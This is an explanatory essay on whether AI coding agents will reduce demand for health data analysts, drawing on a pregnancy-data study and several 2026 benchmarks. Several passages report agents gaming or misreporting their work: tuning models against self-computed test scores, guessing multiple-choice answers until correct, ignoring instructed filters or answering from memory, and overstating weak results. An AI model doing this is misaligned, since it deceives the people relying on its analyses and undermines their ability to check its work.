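Sarwal and colleagues name data security, privacy and the cost of advanced LLMs as obstacles. They see a trade-off between cloud models, which run on a company's computers, and local models, which run on the researcher's own. Only the cloud models produced working programs in the study, but local models keep data in-house and give researchers more control.

The local models were also smaller, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of running locally. They ran on a desktop system with 192 GB of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has but too little for the largest models. Where a model runs doesn't affect how well it writes code. DeepSeek has released R1 for anyone to download, so a hospital with powerful enough servers could run one of the study's successful LLMs itself. Sarwal and colleagues also concede that the smaller models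 might have succeeded with more attempts or different settings.

For the kind of work in this study, the privacy problem is manageable. The LLMs needed only a description of the data, and the researchers ran the code on their own server. A hospital could use a cloud model the same way without sending it any patient records. It would have to be careful with error messages, because they can quote the entry that caused the error, such as a patient's date of birth, and people would naturally paste them into the chat.

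AI agents make this harder, because they usually need access to the data or to output derived from them. Agents also query the LLM many times, which costs more than asking for one page of code, though Sarwal and colleagues give no prices. The researchers call for tests of agents but warn that the tests will need secure access to data and careful management of computing resources.

### ChatPTB, an assistant for preterm birth research

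Sirota and Oskotsky's other LLM project, ChatPTB (short for ChatPreTermBirth), answers questions about research papers. According to March of Dimes (2025), UCSF researchers built it with the technology company Peraton and launched a test version in the summer of 2025. A user can ask about the risk factors for preterm birth, for instance, and get an answer with a list of the papers it is based on. Live Science reports that this reduces hours of searching to seconds.

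ChatPTB draws only on papers that March of Dimes funded. Sirota hopes this will make it more accurate than ChatGPT, but the announcement includes no test results. ChatPTB uses ChatGPT, which was trained on far more than these papers, so March of Dimes's description of the assistant as "trained only on" them is incomplete. ChatPTB probably looks up passages in the papers and has ChatGPT write an answer from them.

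The restriction excludes unreliable web pages, but also good research with other funders, including studies that may contradict the March of Dimes papers. One suggested question is which vaginal bacterium is the most beneficial. Golob and colleagues found that the links between bacteria and preterm birth changed during pregnancy, so a short, confident answer could easily mislead. A careful reader can at least check the answer against the listed sources.

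Oskotsky hopes that clear information will attract scientists from other fields and lead to lasting research partnerships. Tarca, by contrast, predicts fewer wide collaborations. Both could come true, since researchers may need less help with code but still want partners who know about pregnancy.

### What could happen to DREAM challenges?

If an LLM can match the median team in two minutes, organizers have to decide what they want from human entrants. The DREAM Challenges FAQ covers who may enter and how they should license their code, but it doesn't mention AI tools. Individual challenges have additional terms.

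Other competitions have already adapted in different ways. The 2026 competition track at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, applies the conference's general policy on agents and LLMs. IOAI (2026), an international AI olympiad for students, put AI models in a separate track. The organizers of MLGenX, a workshop at another AI conference, went further and designed the *BioReasoning Challenge 2026* to test whether LLMs and agents can predict how cells behave.

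A separate track would be hard to enforce in DREAM, where teams usually work for three to six months and can use whatever tools they like at home. It may be more practical to raise the standard for winning. Gustavo Stolovitzky, DREAM's founder, recently led DREAMx, a competition at NYU Langone Health in which 33 teams predicted the risk of three diseases from genetic data and health records. To win, a model had to significantly outperform both the other teams' models and previously published ones. Under that rule, teams that submitted identical LLM-written models couldn't win. Organizers could also have an LLM write a model before a challenge opens and require entrants to beat it.

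Agents make hidden test data more important. In the pregnancy study, each program calculated its own test score, so an agent could keep changing its model until the score looked good. If it tried 100 independent models, each with a true AUROC of 0.60 and a test score that typically varies by 0.05 by chance, the best score would average about 0.73. DREAM organizers can prevent this by hiding the test answers and limiting the number of submissions, but agents can still misjudge their models during training. DrivenData's *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions* found that agents often overfit the training data and then submitted a worse model than one they had already built.

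The safest test uses answers that don't exist yet, because they can't be in an LLM's training data. In a drug discovery challenge that DREAM and its partners opened in June 2026, teams search for molecules that bind to PGK2, an enzyme that sperm need in order to swim and a possible target for a non-hormonal contraceptive. According to CACHE, which hosts the challenge, the ten best teams from the first round will each choose 50 compounds for the organizers to test in a laboratory. The final ranking is based on the number of new chemical families as well as successful compounds, so a team gains less from finding many versions of the same molecule. However, two teams using the same LLM could choose the same 50 compounds.

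## Is the study a warning for people who analyze health data?

The study is a fair warning that health data analysts' work will change, because AI is very quickly getting better at writing analysis code. There is a weaker case that hospitals and laboratories will need fewer analysts, because AI still does several other parts of the job badly, and cheaper analysis may lead people to ask for more of it.

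The ZeroHedge article that raised the alarm didn't spell out its reasoning, but a reasonable version would be:

1. AI can write the code that analyzes health data.
2. Writing code is a large part of an analyst's job.
3. Employers will therefore need fewer analysts, or need them for different work.

The pregnancy study provides evidence only for the first step, and only for simple programs from the four LLMs that produced any working code. The second step is truer of some jobs than others. Predicting fewer jobs also requires an assumption not on the list, that demand for analysis won't grow enough to keep the same number of people busy.

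### Can AI write the code on its own?

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Data Scientists in Biomedical Research?*, Wang, Danek and colleagues (2024) tested this on a much wider range of work than the pregnancy study did. They turned the analyses from 39 published studies into 293 coding tasks, 128 in Python and 165 in R. The studies had patient data on cBioPortal, a public archive for cancer and genomics research. A task might be to merge patients' records with a table of their gene mutations, or to plot how long patients with each mutation survived.

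For each task, the LLM got a short request, a description of the tables and the correct code for any earlier steps. Its program then had to pass every test the researchers had written. For example, if the task was to count the patients and the right answer was 20, the program had to produce 20.

The researchers used six LLMs: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Google's Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash. All six date from 2024, so they belong to the same generation as the oldest LLM in the pregnancy study. On their first attempt at the Python tasks, most of the LLMs solved 40% to 80% of the easy ones, 15% to 40% of the medium ones and 5% to 15% of the hard ones, which each took more than 15 separate operations.

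Two kinds of help raised accuracy substantially. When a person wrote out the steps of the analysis in the prompt, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 56.6%. When the LLM could run its code and revise it based on the errors, accuracy rose from 34.3% to 45.5%, with most of the gain in the first two rounds. Giving the LLM a search engine barely changed accuracy, perhaps because the software manuals were already in its training data.

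During revision, the LLMs fixed many of their crashes, such as those caused by references to columns that didn't exist, but a larger share of the remaining failures were programs that ran but gave a wrong answer. These are worse than crashes for whoever has to check the work, because a program that counts 212 patients instead of 220 gives no sign that anything is wrong.

### What does human review of the plan add?

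The final version of the paper came out in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in January 2026. According to Live Science, the LLMs got less than 40% of the tasks right when they worked out their own approach. The researchers then had the AI draft a step-by-step plan, which a person reviewed before the AI wrote any code, and accuracy rose to 74%.

Reviewing a plan takes less time than writing one, but the reviewer still has to know what a good plan looks like. Suppose the AI plans to compare survival in patients with and without a mutation, and treats everyone who dropped out of the study as still alive at the end. A statistician would spot the error, but a doctor with no statistical training might approve the plan, and the code would then carry out the flawed plan exactly as written.

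The 74% figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reviewer. An LLM that plans before it codes may do better even if nobody reads the plan. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare reviewed plans with unreviewed ones.

Even 74% accuracy per task is low for a whole study. The 293 tasks average seven or eight per study. If an LLM gets each of seven steps right 74% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all seven right only 12% of the time (0.74⁷). At 95% per step, it would do so 70% of the time. Wang and colleagues supplied the correct code for earlier steps to keep mistakes there from affecting later ones, but nobody supplies that code in a new study.

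They also watched five medical researchers use an LLM to work through tasks from three studies. About 80% of the code that the five submitted came from the LLM. The median share was 84% to 88% on easy tasks, but on hard ones the share was 96% in one study and 28% in another. This suggests that people with varying coding skills can make good use of an LLM. The exercise doesn't measure how much time they saved, because all five had the LLM. The participants also knew they could stop once their code passed the tests, but an analyst working on a new question has no such tests.

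The *Research Papers* page of the team's BioDSA software project gives the final title as *Making large language models reliable data science programming copilots for biomedical research*. "Copilots" fits the findings better than "replace", since the preprint had already reported that LLMs couldn't fully automate the work.

Zifeng Wang told Live Science that the aim is to make the AI's reasoning, plan and intermediate steps visible enough for researchers to supervise them. Wang was a doctoral student at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign during the research and is a co-founder of the company Keiji AI. The company role may give Wang a financial interest in supervised AI tools, but the advice is sensible regardless.

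UCSF researchers have also tried to combine AI's speed with human experts' judgment, which is how UCSF describes their framework for building clinical prediction tools. That judgment is useful partly because clinicians know when and why doctors order tests, which a table of results doesn't show. For example, if doctors order a certain blood test only when they already suspect preeclampsia, a model that uses the test may be relying on the doctors' suspicion rather than predicting anything new.

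### How good are AI agents now?

The LLMs in Wang and colleagues' tests handled one step at a time. AI agents can now run code and revise their work for hours, and researchers have begun to use them to carry out whole studies. In 2026, the best scores on four tests of scientific analysis or coding ranged from 12% to 82%, mainly because the tests involve very different tasks.

The highest score comes from *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating agents that the DeepAutonomy team built and ran on BixBench. Version 1.5 of that test has 54 real analysis scenarios, according to *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026). In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) moved from short analyses to whole studies. In *OmicsBench*, Shaked and Nagisetty (2026) split long analyses into steps and gave them to an agent one by one, much as a scientist would in conversation.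 The lowest score comes from *SCICODEPILE*, in which Sun, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked for single scientific functions.

| Test | What the AI had to do | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| BixBench | Answer questions by analyzing data | 82.4% |
| BixBench3 | Reproduce 138 results from 20 published studies, starting from raw data | 48% |
| OmicsBench | Complete 97 long analyses, made up of 662 steps | 0.57 out of 1, or 0.67 with feedback |
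| SciCodePile | Write one function from a description, in one attempt | 12.3% |

The SciCodePile score deserves the least weight. The top model was the small GPT-5.4-mini, and five attempts per task raised its score only to 15.5%. Another AI model wrote the tests, and although the researchers reviewed the tasks by hand, some tests may have checked for details missing from the task descriptions. The BixBench score is more informative, even though it comes from the system's own developers, because tasks of this size were still a challenge for AI a year earlier, according to Koch and colleagues.

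Results depend on the software around a model as well as the model itself. The DeepAutonomy team's system keeps a checklist, saves every script and table, and retries failed steps. On a separate test about biological databases, the same four models averaged 3% without this system and roughly 30% with it (the report gives both 31.25% and 27.60%). Testing an LLM on its own, as the pregnancy study did, can therefore greatly understate how well the same LLM would perform inside a good agent.

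BixBench3 is the closest of the four to a bioinformatician's daily work. Each agent received a research objective, the raw data and instructions naming the tools, settings and filters that the original researchers had used. Koch and colleagues counted a result as correct if it matched the published one closely enough to keep its main biological meaning, and experts helped set that threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 48%, and three other models scored 46% or 47%.

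Across all the models, an attempt at one study took an average of 6.8 hours and cost $43. At that price, an agent could be worth using even if half of its results were wrong, but only if someone could identify the wrong ones.

Large files caused the most trouble. Models averaged 37% on studies with less than 50 GB of raw data and 10% on those with more than 100 GB. They also did worse on results three or more steps removed from the raw data. Some other failures were trivial. For example, Claude Opus 5 lost marks on three studies because it put some of its output in the wrong format, which a human analyst would fix in a minute.

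Shaked and Nagisetty found the same weakness in long chains of work, where every agent scored lower on steps that built on its own earlier answers than on steps that stood alone. The agents reached a score of 0.7 on 15% to 24% of steps at the first attempt and on 22% to 34% within three attempts. These figures leave out multiple-choice questions because agents tended to guess until they were right.

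The most common fault was returning far too many or far too few results. Some agents used their own statistical filters instead of the ones in the instructions, and some wrote whole answers from memory instead of analyzing the data. A biologist who asked for genes whose activity had at least doubled could get a list made with a looser cutoff, and the list would look normal. This weakens the case for reviewing plans, because an agent can depart from a plan after a person has approved it.

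These scores may already be out of date, because both papers came out before the newest models. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, uses a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the latest figure at up to 27 hours and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

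The trend is more certain than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a consistent error in the estimates of how long people take could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The tasks are mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check, and a model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length.

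Even with these caveats, analysts would be unwise to rely on AI being bad at code. AI can already write simple programs and, increasingly, longer ones too.

### Choosing the question

Progress has been slower on work that a computer can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links this to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. The method works well for coding and mathematics, where a computer can mark millions of attempts. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because the result may take months and people may disagree about whether it was a success. Medicine has the same difficulty, because finding out whether a prediction helps pregnant women can take years, even though a computer can check in seconds whether the program runs.

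An analyst's job often starts with a vague request. If a doctor asks for a model that predicts preterm birth, the analyst has to find out how early in pregnancy the warning must come, and whether to include births that doctors brought forward because of preeclampsia. In the pregnancy study, people made these decisions before the LLMs were prompted, so the study didn't test whether LLMs could make them. Koch and colleagues point out that BixBench3 doesn't test this either.

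The best evidence on open-ended questions comes from AI research rather than medicine. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One of the papers was about TabPFN, an AI model for tables of data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credits for experiments, and had to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original papers' authors then graded the results.

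The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions that closely matched those the authors had taken, so a lack of ideas wasn't the main problem. But they tested the ideas on small or artificial data sets and gave up on their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

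Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach. Still, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Similarly, METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI systems and judged none of the designs useful.

The study implies that AI is much better at coding than at deciding what to code. A biostatistician who helps doctors choose what to measure therefore has less to fear than one who turns finished plans into code.

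### Getting and cleaning the data

AI has made more progress with raw data than the pregnancy study suggests. The LLMs in that study mostly worked with tables that experts had already prepared, but the agents in BixBench3 started with raw files averaging 67 GB per study. Of the 138 results they had to produce, 56 came directly from the raw data, such as a table counting the pieces of RNA in each sample that match each gene. The models got 30% of these right on average, so they can do some of this work but not reliably.

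In all of these tests, someone had already obtained the data. A hospital analyst may spend weeks applying for access to patient records, then find that one clinic recorded weight in pounds and another in kilograms. An agent with access to the records could probably detect that from the numbers. It would have more trouble finding out why 40 samples were missing if only a technician remembered that a freezer had broken.

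Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their data were relatively clean and that messier data could lower the LLMs' scores. If AI becomes good at cleaning data, it will take over one of the most tedious parts of an analyst's work. If it doesn't, analysts may spend an even larger share of their time on cleaning, because the coding that follows will take minutes.

### Checking and interpreting the results

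Agents can find problems in their own work, but they are poor at acting on them. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to get AI reviews of the papers the agents had written, and the reviews included many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents mostly added caveats and continued, whereas a human researcher who learns that a data set is too small would normally look for a bigger one.

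In OmicsBench, telling agents that an answer was wrong and letting them try again raised their average scores by 0.09 to 0.13. That feedback came from an answer key, but in real research someone has to notice the error first, for example by working out a result a second way or seeing that a blood pressure of 900 is impossible.

Tests of office work show a similar gap in judgment. The research group Epoch AI gave models the kind of work its own employees do, such as planning research projects, and graded the output by hand. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models scored 65% on average. Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%. That is a fast improvement, but none of the six models met Epoch's standard for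 employees on any task.

Hong found that the models tended to stick with their first attempt and had difficulty picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so an LLM's approval of its own analysis is weak evidence that the analysis is sound.

Mistakes in interpretation can do the most harm. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study presented weak negative results as real findings, and the experts complained that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. The same thing could easily happen with health data. If someone tests a new marker in 30 women and finds no link to preterm birth, an agent might report that the marker doesn't matter, even though a study that small would miss most real links.

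AI can introduce errors into the written report too. Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026) quotes a preprint by Zhao and colleagues that estimates research papers contained 146,932 made-up citations in 2025. These were especially common in papers by small and early-career teams, the same kind of team that Adi Tarca expects to need fewer collaborators. Many people who know how to code let AI write a first version and then check it by hand, according to a *Nature* feature also quoted in the roundup, but someone who can't read the code can't do that check.

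### Do people make fewer mistakes?

Ian McCulloh, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Live Science that people hold AI to an unfair standard. He described a client who complained that AI missed 15% of cases, without realizing that the company's own employees missed 25%. McCulloh thinks AI has to do better than people but doesn't have to be perfect.

AI's score of 48% on BixBench3 is a weak reason to dismiss it, because the test uses the published study as the answer key. The score therefore measures agreement with one research team's results. A second human team given the same data and instructions wouldn't score 100% either, and the original researchers may have made mistakes.

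But to compare the AI with the employees, the client would need to know how many false alarms each raised, as well as their miss rates. If the task was to find something like faulty records, a program that flagged every record would have a miss rate of zero but be useless.

If 20 hospitals rely on similar LLMs, they could all make the same mistake, whereas their human analysts would mostly make different ones.

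Ethan Goh, a physician and researcher at Stanford University, told Live Science that health care lacks standard tests for judging AI. They are expensive to produce, and new models soon make them outdated. Goh's team aims to develop such standards by the end of 2026. He was speaking about health care in general, and the shortage in data analysis is different. Shaked and Nagisetty discuss nearly 30 other tests of AI in biology, but most of the ones described here score an AI on whether it matches a known answer. An employer deciding whether to replace an analyst needs to know how well AI does when nobody has the answer, and how much harm its mistakes would do.

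### Will employers need fewer analysts?

Whether the study is a warning for analysts depends on how much time AI saves and how much more analysis people want. Suppose an analyst spends 40% of each project on coding. An agent cuts that to 4% of the original project time, but checking its work adds 10%. The project now takes 60 + 4 + 10 = 74% of the original time. A hospital that wants the same number of projects as before needs 26% fewer analysts. If it wants about 35% more projects, it needs the same number of analysts, and if it wants twice as many, it needs more.

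There is a good case that demand for analysts would grow. Wang and colleagues describe a shortage of experienced data scientists as a bottleneck in biomedical research, and many doctors have data that nobody has had time to look at. More analyses would also produce more findings that need checking on new patients, and people would have to design and analyze those follow-up studies. But hospitals and universities have limited budgets, and some will prefer to save the money.

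Technology Networks' *AI co-scientist created to accelerate biomedical research* reports that more than 10,000 laboratories already use a prototype of Biomni, an AI agent for biomedicine. Huang, its developer, calls it a partner for human researchers, not a replacement. But the number of laboratories using Biomni doesn't show whether it is doing work they would otherwise have paid an analyst for or work they would never have done.

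Universities are still expanding in the field. The Stanford Department of Biomedical Data Science (2026) reports that it is hiring faculty and offering more training. UCSF reports that its master's program in AI and drug discovery has prepared students for careers in bioinformatics and related fields, and that one graduate got a job at the biotechnology company Genentech through a final project. This is limited evidence from institutions that want to attract students, and it doesn't measure how many jobs there are. New courses also reflect what universities expected when they planned them, possibly before agents could work for hours at a time.

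Job advertisements would be a better guide, especially if they separated entry-level jobs from senior ones. But a fall in advertisements wouldn't prove that AI was responsible, because research grants fund many of these jobs and grant budgets change for other reasons.

The warning is most convincing for people at the start of their careers. New analysts usually begin with simple, well-defined programs, which are the kind AI writes best. An employer could reasonably decide to give that work to an agent and keep only the senior staff who check it. But senior analysts learned to spot errors partly by writing simple programs and getting them wrong. If every employer did this, in ten years there might be too few people able to review an AI's plan.

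AI could also help beginners learn. One of the five researchers in Wang and colleagues' user study said that working with the LLM had helped them learn programming and data analysis, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could code better afterwards. A fair test would be to take the LLM away after a few months and compare the participants' coding with that of beginners who had learned without one.
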